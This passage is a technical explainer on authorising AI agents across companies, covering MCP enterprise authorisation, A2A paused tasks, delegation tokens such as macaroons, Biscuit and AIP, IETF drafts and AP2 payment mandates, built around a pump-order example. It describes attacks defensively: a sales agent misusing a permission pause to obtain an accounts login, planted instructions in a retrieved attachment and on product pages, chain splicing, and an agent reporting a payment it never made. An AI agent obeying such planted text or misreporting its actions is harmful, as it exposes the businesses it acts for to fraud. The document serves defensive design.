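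Zhou and colleagues recommend moving to client metadata documents. That would end open registration, but a thief could still publish his own file under someone else's name, and the manager would have to notice the wrong host on the consent page to catch it. On 72 of the 119 servers, the page didn't show the redirect address. A supplier that changes its registration method without fixing its consent page would still be vulnerable to much the same attack.

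### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

In the ordinary flow, every employee has to log in and approve access at every MCP server. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to MCP, lets the employer decide instead, through its identity provider. This is the system that already logs its staff in to email and other services. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June 2026 that the extension was stable. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* page sets out the steps, which for the pump order would be:

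1. The manager logs in to the purchasing agent's application through the manufacturer's identity provider. The application keeps the proof of her login.
2. The application sends this proof to the identity provider and asks for access to the supplier's order server.
3. The identity provider checks the manufacturer's rules, such as whether the manager's department may place orders. If the rules allow it, the provider signs an assertion addressed to the supplier's authorisation server.
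4. The application exchanges the assertion for an access token at that server, and the manager never sees a consent page.

The assertion is a short signed file:

```
{
  "iss": "login.buyer.example",
  "sub": "manager-17",
  "aud": "login.sales.example",
  "client_id": "purchasing-agent",
  "resource": "orders.sales.example",
  "scope": "quotes:read orders:create",
  "jti": "7f3a...",
  "iat": 1796472000,
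  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The first three fields identify the identity provider, the employee and the authorisation server that may accept the assertion. The supplier's server verifies the signature and checks that the assertion is addressed to it, that `client_id` matches the software presenting the assertion, and that `resource` is a server it issues tokens for. It stores `jti`, a unique number, so that nobody can use the assertion twice during the five minutes it is valid. The supplier can still refuse to issue a token, or grant fewer permissions than the assertion lists.

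The manufacturer mainly gains control, because an administrator can remove the manager's access in one place if she leaves. According to MCP's documentation, this takes effect immediately, but a token that the supplier has already issued may keep working until it expires. In the Python guide's sample, the token expires after five minutes. The application then needs a new assertion, which the identity provider refuses to issue.

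Besides scopes, the assertion can carry structured details of what the client may do. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the draft standard behind the extension, includes an optional field for these details. The manufacturer could use it to state a limit of 40,000 dollars, which an ordinary scope doesn't express, but the supplier's software would have to support the field and enforce the limit. That version of the draft expired on 22 November 2026.

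### Whether the extension works between strangers

Parecki and colleagues designed the method for an authorisation server that already trusts the identity provider for staff logins. The supplier would therefore need to have connected its login system to the manufacturer's and stored the manufacturer's public keys. Under the draft, the supplier could then automatically create an account for each new employee of the manufacturer. It couldn't do this for an employee of an unknown company, because a valid signature on an assertion doesn't show that the signer is a customer.

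The purchasing agent's application also needs an identifier and a secret from the supplier's authorisation server. In the Python guide, someone has to set these up by hand because the server doesn't allow software to register itself for this kind of access. The guide's client doesn't look up the authorisation server through the order server, so a developer has to enter each supplier's issuer in advance.

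The first adopters fit this pattern. The Model Context Protocol blog announcement names Okta as the first identity provider and lists Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase among the services. These companies sell software that their customers' staff log in to, so the two sides usually have a contract before an agent connects. The extension would suit the manufacturer's repeat orders from a supplier whose portal its staff already use. The ordinary flow suits a first order better, because a client metadata document needs no advance setup and the manager can open an account herself.

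### Authentication and paused tasks in A2A

A2A leaves more of this to the two companies. The sales agent's Agent Card can list the kinds of credential it accepts: API keys, ordinary web logins, bearer tokens, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth), and certificates that both sides present when they connect. The supplier's server has to check the purchasing agent's credential on every request, so a successful check at the start of a negotiation doesn't cover the order at the end. Suppliers may require different kinds of credential, so a purchasing agent needs software for several methods.

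A task can also need further permission partway through. Suppose the sales agent has accepted the order and wants to book a delivery slot in the manufacturer's warehouse calendar. It sets the task's state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and normally adds a message explaining what it needs. The task pauses while the purchasing agent asks the manager or another system that can grant access. The credential should then reach the sales agent by a separate, secure route, and the work continues.

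The pause is only a request for permission, and A2A doesn't define how the manager approves it or what limits apply. If the task later moves back to "working", that doesn't show she agreed to anything. The warehouse's system still has to check the credential that arrives with the booking, as it would for any other caller.

A dishonest sales agent could use the same state to seek access it should not have. It might pause the pump order and ask for a login to the manufacturer's accounts system "to confirm payment". A purchasing agent that treats every pause as routine might hand the login over. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by letting only its own authorisation server issue such credentials, each for a named system and permission. That server can refuse the sales agent access to the accounts system, whatever reason the agent gives.

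## Passing authority from one agent to another

An access token covers one piece of software, but agents also hand work to other agents. Suppose the purchasing agent hires a procurement firm's negotiating agent to bargain with the pump supplier. Once the two sides agree on a price of $40,000, the negotiating agent starts a short-lived payment agent, which asks the manufacturer's payment service to send the money. The payment service has never dealt with this agent and must check whether the manufacturer's purchasing manager allowed the payment, but she gave her permission to the purchasing agent, two handoffs earlier.

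If the purchasing agent passed its own access token down the chain, the procurement firm's software could do everything the purchasing agent can, and the payment service's log would show the purchasing agent as the sender. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that delegation should replace this kind of impersonation. A delegated credential identifies both the person who gave the authority and the agent that uses it. According to the paper, existing OAuth methods work well for agents inside one company but may fall short when agents work across companies.

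### The intersection rule

Attenuation means narrowing authority as it passes from one agent to the next. The rule is that an agent may do only what every earlier grant in the chain allows. If grant *i* permits a set of actions *S*ᵢ, with a spending limit *B*ᵢ and an expiry time *T*ᵢ, then the *n*th agent may take the actions in

*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ,

up to the smallest of the limits and until the earliest of the expiry times. The symbol ∩ means that only actions found in all the sets remain. Suppose the manager approves the purchase at noon:

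| Grant | Actions | Payees | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to purchasing agent | Get quotes, order, pay | Forty pump suppliers | $50,000 | 12:50 |
| Purchasing agent to negotiating agent | Order, pay | The chosen supplier | $40,000 | 12:30 |
| Negotiating agent to payment agent | Pay, change delivery address | Anyone | $45,000 | 12:40 |
| **What the payment agent may do** | Pay | The chosen supplier | $40,000 | 12:30 |

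The payment agent can pay because all three grants include paying. It can't change the delivery address because the negotiating agent never had that right to pass on. The $45,000 limit and the 12:40 expiry have no effect because the purchasing agent had already set a lower limit and an earlier expiry.

These limits cap each agent separately, so somebody still has to add up what several agents spend. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running many agents, caps each new grant at what remains of the giver's budget. If the purchasing agent had already spent $15,000 of its $50,000, it could pass on only $35,000, which isn't enough for the pumps.

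When an agent tries to pass on more authority than it has, Darapaneni and colleagues would limit the grant to the requested rights that the agent holds and record what they removed. In their example, an attachment to a complaint contains a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent that passes on the instruction has no right to make refunds, so the next agent doesn't receive that right, and the record shows that the request came from a retrieved document. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, instead treats such a request as malformed and rejects it. Rejection seems safer for a 40,000-dollar payment, because a request for a right that nobody granted may mean that someone has tampered with the chain of grants.

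Ordinary software should calculate the intersection, since a language model could misread a limit or follow instructions planted in the text it reads. *Bounded Agents* (2026) leaves this calculation to the system around the model. The result is only an upper bound on what the agent may do, as *Agent-ZTA* (2026) points out. For example, if the procurement firm reports a break-in at 12:10, the payment service can refuse a request that every grant allows.

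Requests for data need limits on purpose and destination too. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent is allowed to summarise a confidential contract and send the result to the user or to internal systems. It hands the formatting to a second agent, which is allowed to send its output only to the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address to the second agent's allowed destinations, the handoff fails before the second agent starts work.

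Darapaneni and colleagues estimate what these checks are worth with some invented rates. Suppose each handoff has an 8% chance of asking for more authority than the sender has. If nobody checks, the chance that the final action exceeds the original authority after *k* handoffs is

1 − (1 − 0.08)ᵏ,

or 8.0% after one handoff, 22.1% after three and 48.7% after eight. If a check at each handoff catches 95% of the excess requests, the figure for eight handoffs falls to 3.16%. A further check on the final action, one that catches 90% of the rest, brings it down to 0.32%.

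The calculation treats the handoffs as independent, but an attacker who controls the text entering the chain could cause problems at every handoff. The calculation also leaves out agents that misunderstand the task without exceeding their authority, which happens in 34% of eight-handoff chains at the example's rates. Checks on authority don't reduce this risk. A shorter chain reduces both risks. The manufacturer could let the negotiating agent agree on the price and have the purchasing agent make the payment itself, which would remove two of the three handoffs.

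### OAuth token exchange

In OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020 also known as RFC 8693, an authorisation server handles each handoff. The purchasing agent sends the server its own token and asks for a narrower one for the negotiating agent. After the last handoff, the payment agent's token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "manager-17",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1796473800,
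  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "negotiating-agent",
      "act": {"sub": "purchasing-agent"}
    }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the manager, whose authority the agents are using. The outermost `act` field identifies the agent that is acting now, and the fields inside it list the earlier agents. This shows the payment service who took part, but not what limits each agent set. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the server writes this list without cryptographic confirmation from the agents that delegated.

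Sweeney (2026) writes in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* that the standard treats the list of earlier agents as information only and doesn't require authority to narrow as it passes from one agent to the next. A server can still refuse to issue a token that grants more authority than the previous one, but the payment service has to trust the server to have done so.

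The list can also be false. An agent may request a new token by submitting one token for the person it acts for and another for the agent that will act. Suppose an intruder controls the negotiating agent, which also works for other clients. The intruder could combine the manufacturer's token with an agent token from another client's order, and the server could then sign a record of a delegation that never happened. Sweeney reports that this flaw, called chain splicing, became public on an IETF mailing list in February 2026.

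A related specification, identity chaining, covers handoffs between companies. An agent exchanges a token from its own company's server for a signed assertion that the other company's server accepts. This passes the manager's identity to the other company, but Sweeney notes that it doesn't limit what each agent may do.

### Transaction tokens

A transaction token protects a request as it moves through one company's systems. When the payment service receives the order to pay 40,000 dollars, its outer server exchanges the access token for a transaction token that contains the amount and the payee. The fraud check, the ledger and the transfer system receive the same signed token. An intruder in the fraud-check program can't change the amount without invalidating the signature.

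*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) requires exactly one issuing service in each trust domain (a group of systems under common security rules). The tokens are expected to last minutes at most, but a token may outlive the access token it is based on if the issuing service's policy permits. Allowing this breaks the expiry part of the intersection rule. The extra minutes may do little harm inside the payment service, where the token covers a single payment.

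The April 2026 version of *Transaction Tokens For Agents* would add fields for the agent and for the person or system that started it. These fields would help the payment service's internal programs identify who requested the payment, but they wouldn't help the service check what happened earlier at platform A and the procurement firm, which are separate trust domains.

### Macaroons and Biscuit

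Macaroons, which date from 2014, let an agent narrow a token without contacting a server. They use a function called HMAC, which computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Suppose the payment service has a secret *k* and issues a token with the identifier *id*. It computes

*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*),
*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "at most 50,000 dollars"),

and gives the purchasing agent the identifier, the limit and *t*₁. The agent adds a tighter limit by computing

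*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "at most 40,000 dollars")

and passes on *t*₂ in place of *t*₁. The negotiating agent can add more limits, but it can't remove the last one because it can't work backwards from *t*₂ to *t*₁. The payment service starts from *k*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the code it received.

A macaroon works well when the same company issues and checks it. But checking one requires the secret key *k*, so any other company that can check a macaroon can also forge one, as Asor points out in *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026). A macaroon also shows the limits on its use but not which agent added each one.

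Biscuit tokens replace the shared secret with digital signatures. The issuer writes the first block of the token, creates a new key pair (*sk*₁, *pk*₁), and computes

*s*₀ = Sign(*sk*₀, [*block*₀, *pk*₁]).

The issuer creates a key pair, signs the first block and the new public key with its own private key, and gives the holder the token and the new private key, *sk*₁. To narrow the token, the holder writes another block, creates another key pair, signs the block and the new public key with *sk*₁, and passes on the token with only the newest private key. Anyone with the issuer's public key, *pk*₀, can check the whole chain but can't create a token. An agent that receives the token can't remove the last block, because it doesn't have the private key needed to continue from the block before.

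The limits in a Biscuit token are written as rules in Datalog, a simple language for logical conditions. A rule can require, for example, that the payee is the pump supplier and that the time is before 12:30. The keys that link the blocks are temporary and don't identify the agents, so the payment service can tell which agent added a block only if the block includes the agent's name.

| Design | Who can narrow authority | Who can check it | What remains visible |
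|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The authorisation server | Services that trust that server | The agents' names, if the server includes them |
| Transaction tokens | The issuing service, when it creates the token | Systems in one trust domain | The original request |
| Macaroons | Any holder | Anyone with the root secret | The limits, but not who added them |
| Biscuit | Any holder | Anyone with the issuer's public key | The limits, and names if the blocks include them |

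South recommends token exchange where one organisation manages the agents, and macaroons or Biscuit for looser networks. Token exchange uses a central server, which adds delay but makes it easier to withdraw authority. No server tracks where macaroons or Biscuit tokens have gone, so cancelling the purchasing agent's access may not stop the payment agent in time.

Cryptography also doesn't help an agent choose sensible limits. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose the scope, while attenuation only stops later agents from widening it. If the purchasing agent passes on its full 50,000-dollar limit for a 40,000-dollar order, every check will succeed.

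### A delegation token signed by the user

Server-issued tokens show what the server recorded, so a verifier may want evidence from the manager herself. South, Marro and colleagues propose three linked tokens in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). The first is an ordinary login token for the manager, and the second describes the purchasing agent. The third is a delegation token, which the manager signs. It refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, and can state the task, its limits and an expiry time. A payment service that trusts the manager's login provider can check all three.

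South and colleagues describe a project management agent, Alice, that asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data. Alice sends the request and its limits in ordinary language. Bob replies with a precise version, such as read-only access to the total amount and vendor name in the 2025 transactions. The user or Alice approves this version, and the system logs it.

This makes misunderstandings easier to spot, but the limits still depend on how language models interpret the written instructions. If the purchasing agent writes "pay for the pumps, about 40,000 dollars", the negotiating agent might turn that into a limit of 45,000, and the purchasing agent might approve it. A human check would be safer, although South and colleagues acknowledge that people miss errors in long policies. They leave testing how accurately instructions are translated into limits to future work.

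An agent might need a separate login flow for each service, and the login provider could track it across services. If the negotiating agent's company has to apply the limits, the manufacturer depends on that company to apply them properly.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds a protocol for agents, the Agent Identity Protocol, on top of Biscuit. The protocol has two kinds of identifier, which work much like `did:web` and `did:key` names. An `aip:web` identifier points to a key file on a domain and suits a long-lived agent. An `aip:key` identifier is the public key itself and suits an agent that exists for only a few minutes.

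The agent signs its own identity file. Prakash argues that the signature lets a verifier detect a forged file even if an attacker takes over the domain. As with a signed Agent Card, this works only if the verifier already knows the agent's key.

An AIP token starts with an authority block, which sets the overall limits. Each agent that passes authority on adds a delegation block with its own limits and a reason. The agent that does the work can add a completion block with the result. For the pump payment, a simplified token might contain:

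```
Block 0: authority
  signer:    aip:web:buyer.example/approvals
  delegate:  aip:web:platform-a.example/purchasing
  scope:     quote, order, pay
  budget:    5000000 cents
  max_depth: 2
  expires:   12:50

Block 1: delegation
  signer:    aip:web:platform-a.example/purchasing
  delegate:  aip:web:procurement.example/negotiator
  scope:     order, pay
  budget:    4000000 cents
  expires:   12:30
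  context:   "Buy 200 water pumps"

Block 2: delegation
  signer:    aip:web:procurement.example/negotiator
  delegate:  aip:key:ed25519:z6Mkf...
  scope:     pay
  budget:    4000000 cents
  expires:   12:30
  context:   "Pay the supplier's invoice"

Block 3: completion
  signer:    aip:key:ed25519:z6Mkf...
  status:    completed
  result:    sha256:e3b0...
```

The payment service checks the signatures, confirms that each delegation stays within the limits of the one before, and counts the delegations. A third delegation would exceed the maximum depth of two, so the payment agent can't hand the job to another agent. The budget is a spending limit for this token, but AIP doesn't track what the agent has spent, so the payment service has to.

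By default, the completion block contains only the payment agent's account of what happened. The agent could report a payment it never made, and the signature would show only who made the claim. The negotiating agent or an outside checker can add a signed confirmation, but AIP doesn't require one.

AIP has a compact format for a single handoff and a chained format for a series of handoffs. The compact format is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a widely used form of signed token, so existing software can read it. The chained format is a Biscuit token. If the purchasing agent holds a compact token, it needs a new token in the chained format to delegate. Agents can send either kind to an MCP server in an HTTP header or attach it to an A2A task.

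### What the AIP tests measured

Prakash wrote AIP software in Rust and Python and tested it on one laptop-class computer. Checking a compact token took an average of 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each delegation added roughly 340 to 380 bytes to a chained token. With two delegations, as in the pump example, a chained token was about 1.2 to 1.3 kilobytes, and checking it took 0.40 milliseconds in Rust and 0.25 in Python.

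In another test, one agent delegated a task to a second, and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2,749, or 0.086%. The percentage is small mainly because the two model calls took almost all the time. The measurement comes from only ten runs on one machine and leaves out the time a payment service would need to download an unfamiliar firm's identity file.

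Prakash then tried six attacks, 100 times each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while a setup without signatures accepted them all. A plain JWT, without AIP's delegation rules, stopped four of the six attacks:

| Attack | In the pump order | Plain JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the granted scope | The payment agent tries to change the delivery address | Rejected |
| Delegating too many times | The payment agent hands the job to another agent | Accepted |
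| Using an expired token | The payment agent presents its token a minute late | Rejected |
| Signing with the wrong key | A thief signs a token in the manufacturer's name | Rejected |
| Leaving the reason blank | The negotiating agent delegates without saying why | Accepted |
| Altering the token | Someone changes one character of it | Rejected |

The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that AIP introduces, a maximum delegation depth and a required reason. A plain JWT has neither rule to enforce. Any text satisfies the requirement for a reason. Each attack breaks a known rule in the same way every time, so repeating it 100 times shows that the software applies the rule consistently but adds little evidence about other attacks.

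The tests leave out several threats that Prakash describes elsewhere in the paper. A thief who copies a valid token at 12:10 may be able to use it until 12:30, unless the connection or some other check prevents it. Two agents could work together to misuse authority they both legitimately have. A careless payment service could skip a check. AIP's first version has no working way to revoke tokens, so it relies on them expiring in less than an hour. Prakash has not yet tested AIP with live users, between companies or against a real OAuth setup, so the results mainly show that checking a chain is fast and that the basic rules work.

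### Where the IETF drafts stand

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) counts AIP among a few early proposals that agree on basic aims, such as keeping the chain visible and narrowing authority at each handoff. It calls this agreement a shared intuition, not yet a settled consensus. The IETF's OAuth working group expanded its remit in June 2026 to include agents acting for users, and Sweeney says that several dozen individual drafts now address some part of agent identity or delegation. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it.

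The drafts differ on whether a server should take part in every handoff. Asor would let agents narrow tokens themselves. In the September 2026 version of *Agent Delegation Chain*, each delegation is cryptographically linked to the one before, so a verifier can check the scope, depth and expiry of the whole chain offline. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) takes a similar approach for agents in different organisations, and the verifier rejects the chain if any link breaks the rule.

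Sweeney prefers a server that issues every delegation token and keeps the underlying passwords and access tokens. The agent asks the server to make the payment and never sees the credential. If the manager withdraws her permission, the server can cancel every token that depends on it. But the payment can't go ahead if the server is down, and the procurement firm would have to use a server that the manufacturer trusts.

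| Draft | Purpose | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining | Carry identity between companies' servers | Approved for publication |
| Transaction Tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | Protect a request inside one trust domain | Working group agreed; due to go to the IETF's steering group this month |
| Transaction Tokens For Agents (Raut) | Add details of the agent | Individual draft; May version expired on 23 November |
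| Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0 (Liu and colleagues) | Record more than the agents' names | Individual draft; expires on 8 December |
| Agent Delegation Chain (Asor) | Narrow authority and check it offline | Individual draft; updated in September |
| Attenuated Delegation Profile (Hassan) | Check every link across organisations | Individual draft; expires on 6 March 2027 |
| Credential Delegation Protocol (Sweeney) | Send every handoff through a server | Individual draft; expires on 29 January 2027 |

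The two drafts closest to becoming standards don't require each agent to pass on less authority than it received, and the drafts that do are all individual proposals. A payment service that wanted to check the pump order's full chain of delegation would have to choose one of those proposals and persuade platform A and the procurement firm to use it. It couldn't get the chain from AP2 either, because AP2 doesn't cover delegation between agents.

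## Signed authorisation for a payment

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers a shorter chain, with one person, one shopping agent and one purchase. It gives the seller and payment companies signed evidence of what the person allowed the agent to buy. Unlike the scope `orders:create`, an AP2 mandate can limit the purchasing agent to 200 pumps of one model, from one supplier, up to a set price.

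Google published version 0.1 of AP2 in September 2025 with three kinds of mandate. An intent mandate recorded the user's instructions, a cart mandate recorded an exact basket of goods, and a payment mandate went to the card network and the bank. Version 0.2 has two, the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate. Google released it while donating AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The alliance announced its plans for the protocol on 28 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Version 0.2 is the latest, but some papers describe the older intent and cart mandates.

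### Five roles and the approval screen

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles. Suppose the manufacturer pays for the pumps with a company card.

| Role | In the pump order | Task | May a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The purchasing agent | Finds the goods, prepares the order and presents the mandates | Yes, AP2 expects this |
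| Merchant | The supplier | Signs the order and checks the Checkout Mandate | Yes, except for the checks |
| Credential provider | The wallet company that holds the card details | Checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token | Yes, except for the checks |
| Merchant payment processor | The supplier's card processor | Checks that the token is for this order and takes the payment | Yes, except for the checks |
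| Trusted surface | The screen on which the purchasing manager approves | Shows her the terms, gets her consent and creates the signed mandates | No |

One company can play several roles. Platform A could provide both the purchasing agent and the approval screen, and the supplier could process its own card payments. A company that does this takes on the checks for each role.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model, including the buyer's own agent, as a potential attacker. It therefore doesn't allow a model to run the approval screen. If a model ran the screen, text planted on a product page could make it show the manager an order for 40,000 dollars while she signed one for 400,000. Later checks would accept the larger order because her signature would be genuine.

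The checks on mandates have to run in deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that always gives the same result for the same input. The supplier can let a language model negotiate the price, but not decide whether a mandate is valid. A model might misread a limit, or approve a mandate because the order contains an instruction to approve it. Deterministic checks also help in a dispute, because someone can run them again months later and get the same answer.

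AP2 offers two ways to sign the manager's consent. In the first, an issuer that the other parties trust, such as her bank, puts a credential in her digital wallet beforehand, and the wallet signs the mandates with the matching key. In the second, platform A shows her the terms on its own trusted surface and, once she agrees, signs with its own key. The agent must have no access to that key except through that surface.

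The second method is simpler because the manager doesn't need a credential. But the signature then shows only that platform A vouches for her consent, and each supplier and payment company has to decide whether to trust platform A. An intruder who controlled the platform's signing system could create valid mandates for orders the manager never saw.

### Open and closed mandates

The Checkout Mandate shows the supplier what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate shows the payment companies how much the agent may pay, to whom, and from which card or account. Each can be either open, which means it sets limits in advance, or closed, which means it covers one exact purchase.

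| | Open | Closed | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | Acceptable products, quantities and merchants | The exact order, signed by the merchant | The merchant |
| Payment Mandate | Limits such as a maximum amount and a list of payees | The exact amount, payee and payment method, with a link to the order | The credential provider, the merchant's processor and sometimes the card network |

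Every purchase ends with a signed closed pair. If the manager is present, the approval screen signs it for her. If she is away, the screen has already signed an open pair, and the agent signs the closed one.

### A purchase with the manager present

With the manager at her screen, the pump order would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent and the sales agent agree on 200 pumps for 40,000 dollars. The supplier's software writes out the order and signs it.
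2. The purchasing agent asks the credential provider which cards it can use, and picks one.
3. It drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate and passes them to the approval screen.
4. The screen shows the manager the goods, the price and the card. She approves with her fingerprint, for example, and the screen's software signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase. The provider may first ask the card network for the token.
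6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier. The supplier checks the signature, confirms that the mandate contains the latest version of the order, and starts the payment.
7. The supplier's processor confirms that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The processor and the supplier each issue a signed receipt.

The agent carries both mandates, but it can't change them without invalidating the signatures. The card issuer can still ask the manager to confirm the payment again.

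According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this process, because the manager sees and approves the exact order anyway. The mandates matter more when nobody is present to check the final price.

### A purchase with the manager away

AP2 illustrates this case with a pair of gold trainers. The user sets a ceiling of 200 dollars, allows one shop and gives the agent an hour, and the agent buys the shoes for 199 dollars. The same fields work for the pumps. Suppose the manager will pay up to 230 dollars a pump, or 46,000 dollars in total, and wants the order placed between noon and 1 p.m. on 5 December. A simplified open Payment Mandate would contain:

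```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range",
     "currency": "USD", "max": 4600000},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": [{"id": "supplier-1",
                  "name": "Pump Supplier"}]},
    {"type": "payment.reference",
     "conditional_transaction_id": "Fz4k..."}
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "(the agent's public key)"},
  "iat": 1796472000,
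  "exp": 1796475600
}
```

The first two constraints are the maximum price in cents and the allowed payee. The third is a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, which ties the payment limits to the limits on the goods. The `cnf` field holds the purchasing agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. The last two lines give the issue and expiry times. AP2 recommends the earliest expiry that gives the agent enough time to finish its task.

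The open Checkout Mandate has the same key and times. Its constraints are the supplier's name and 200 units of one product, identified by the supplier's product number. The manager approves both open mandates on the trusted surface and leaves.

Call either open mandate *M*₀. The trusted surface signs it with the user's key, *sk*ᵤ:

*s*₀ = Sign(*sk*ᵤ, *M*₀).

At 12:20 the agent has a signed order from the supplier for 40,000 dollars. It writes the closed mandate *M*₁ and signs it, along with a hash of the open one, using its own key, *sk*ₐ:

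*s*₁ = Sign(*sk*ₐ, [*M*₁, SHA-256(*M*₀)]).

The credential provider gets the open and closed Payment Mandates, and the supplier gets the open and closed Checkout Mandates. Each checks *s*₀ with the user's public key and *s*₁ with the agent's public key, which it takes from *M*₀. Each also confirms that *M*₁ is within every limit in *M*₀. The supplier's processor then checks the Payment Mandates again.

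| What the agent submits | Supplier's check | Credential provider's check |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of the right pumps for $40,000 at 12:20 | Passes | Passes |
| The same pumps for $47,000 | Passes | Fails, over the ceiling |
| 200 wastewater pumps for $40,000 | Fails, wrong product | Passes |
| 150 of the right pumps for $30,000 | Fails, wrong quantity | Passes |
| 200 of the right pumps for $40,000 at 1:05 p.m. | Fails, expired | Fails, expired |

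The credential provider checks the money and the supplier checks the goods, so the manufacturer depends on the supplier to refuse an order for the wrong pumps. A dishonest or careless supplier could skip that check, and the payment would still go through. The manufacturer can protect itself by having platform A run the same check in ordinary code before the agent's key signs anything. AP2 suggests this as one way to guard the key but doesn't require it.

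The order for 150 pumps fails because AP2 requires the quantities of goods to match exactly. The agent therefore can't buy 150 pumps now and 50 later under one open Checkout Mandate. The specification is less clear about substitutes. If the manager accepts either of two models, the matching rule adds up the acceptable units and would allow 100 of each, but the description of the same field allows only one of the acceptable products in the order. Two suppliers could disagree about whether a mixed order is valid.

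For the Checkout Mandate, version 0.2 defines limits only on goods and merchants. It has no standard limit on the delivery address or date, so an agent could send the pumps to the wrong warehouse without breaking any rule in the mandate. Developers can define further limits, but a verifier must reject any mandate that contains a limit its software doesn't recognise. The verifier can then return the error `unresolved_constraint`, and the agent can ask the manager to approve the exact order.

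Some parts of the documentation also contradict each other. AP2 defines the price ceiling as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a ceiling of 100.50. A program that read this figure as cents would set a limit of about one dollar. AP2 requires an exact match on the mandate's type, but gives the type of a closed Checkout Mandate as `mandate.checkout.1` in one place and `mandate.checkout` in another. Mistakes like these are easy to correct, but until they are fixed, two honest companies could reject each other's mandates.

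### How a hash ties both mandates to one order

The credential provider doesn't see the order, so it needs some other way to tell which purchase the payment is for. Let *J* be the full text of the order with the supplier's signature attached. The agent's software computes

*h* = B(SHA-256(*J*)),

where B is the same text encoding as in a signed Agent Card. The closed Checkout Mandate contains *J* and *h*, and the closed Payment Mandate contains only *h*. If a thief attaches the Payment Mandate to an order for laptops, the hash of that order won't match. The match also fails if the supplier changes the price after the manager approves.

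An order is easy to guess because the supplier may sell only a few dozen pumps at published prices. Someone at the credential provider could therefore try to find out what the manufacturer had bought by hashing every likely order and comparing each result with *h*. The supplier's signature makes this harder because it is part of *J*, and only the supplier can produce it.

However, the snoop could pose as a customer and ask the supplier to sign each likely order. A deterministic signature method such as Ed25519 always produces the same signature for the same order, so one of these signed orders could hash to *h*. The guesses don't match if the method is randomised, because each signature on the same order is different. AP2 therefore forbids deterministic signatures on the order and lists ECDSA, a widely used signature method, as acceptable.

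Under an exception in AP2's security notes, a supplier may use a deterministic signing method if it adds a salt (a random string) to the order. Adding a salt is safer even with ECDSA, because some software libraries produce ECDSA signatures without fresh randomness, and the supplier may not know that its own library does.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the wider purchase from catalogue to order updates, can carry AP2 mandates. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) allows only three forms of ECDSA. Once both sides have agreed to use AP2, the supplier must refuse any order without a Checkout Mandate, which stops an attacker from avoiding the mandates by switching to an ordinary checkout. This version of the extension, from January 2026, predates AP2 0.2 and stores the supplier's signature differently. A developer who connects the two therefore has to check which versions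 the other side supports.

### What each party can see

Both mandates use selective disclosure, with the same salted hashes as the SD-Card. If the manager had approved four suppliers in advance, the agent could show the chosen supplier its own entry in the list and leave the other three as hashes, so that supplier wouldn't learn who its competitors were. The trusted surface can also add decoy hashes to hide how many suppliers were on the list.

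Using two mandates instead of one reveals less to each party. The credential provider learns the amount and the payee but not which pumps the manufacturer bought. The supplier learns what the agent may buy but should not need the card details or the 46,000-dollar ceiling.

The supplier may still learn the manufacturer's maximum price. In AP2's example of a purchase made while the user is away, the payment token includes the open Payment Mandate so that the supplier's processor can check it. The agent can't hide the maximum amount, because the processor needs it for the check. A supplier that processes its own payments could therefore see that the manufacturer was willing to pay up to 230 dollars a pump, and ask for more next time.

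### Receipts

After checking a Checkout Mandate, the supplier must return a signed Checkout Receipt, whether it accepts or rejects the order. The receipt gives the result, the issuer, the time, and either an order number or an error. It includes a hash of the closed mandate, so nobody can attach the receipt to a different purchase. The processor signs a similar Payment Receipt with a payment number and sends it to the agent, the credential provider, and sometimes the card network.

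The agent's next step depends on the error. `invalid_credential` means that the mandate failed verification, and `invalid_mandate` means that the mandate doesn't permit this purchase. Both errors are final. If the error is `mandates_not_supported`, the agent can try an ordinary checkout instead.

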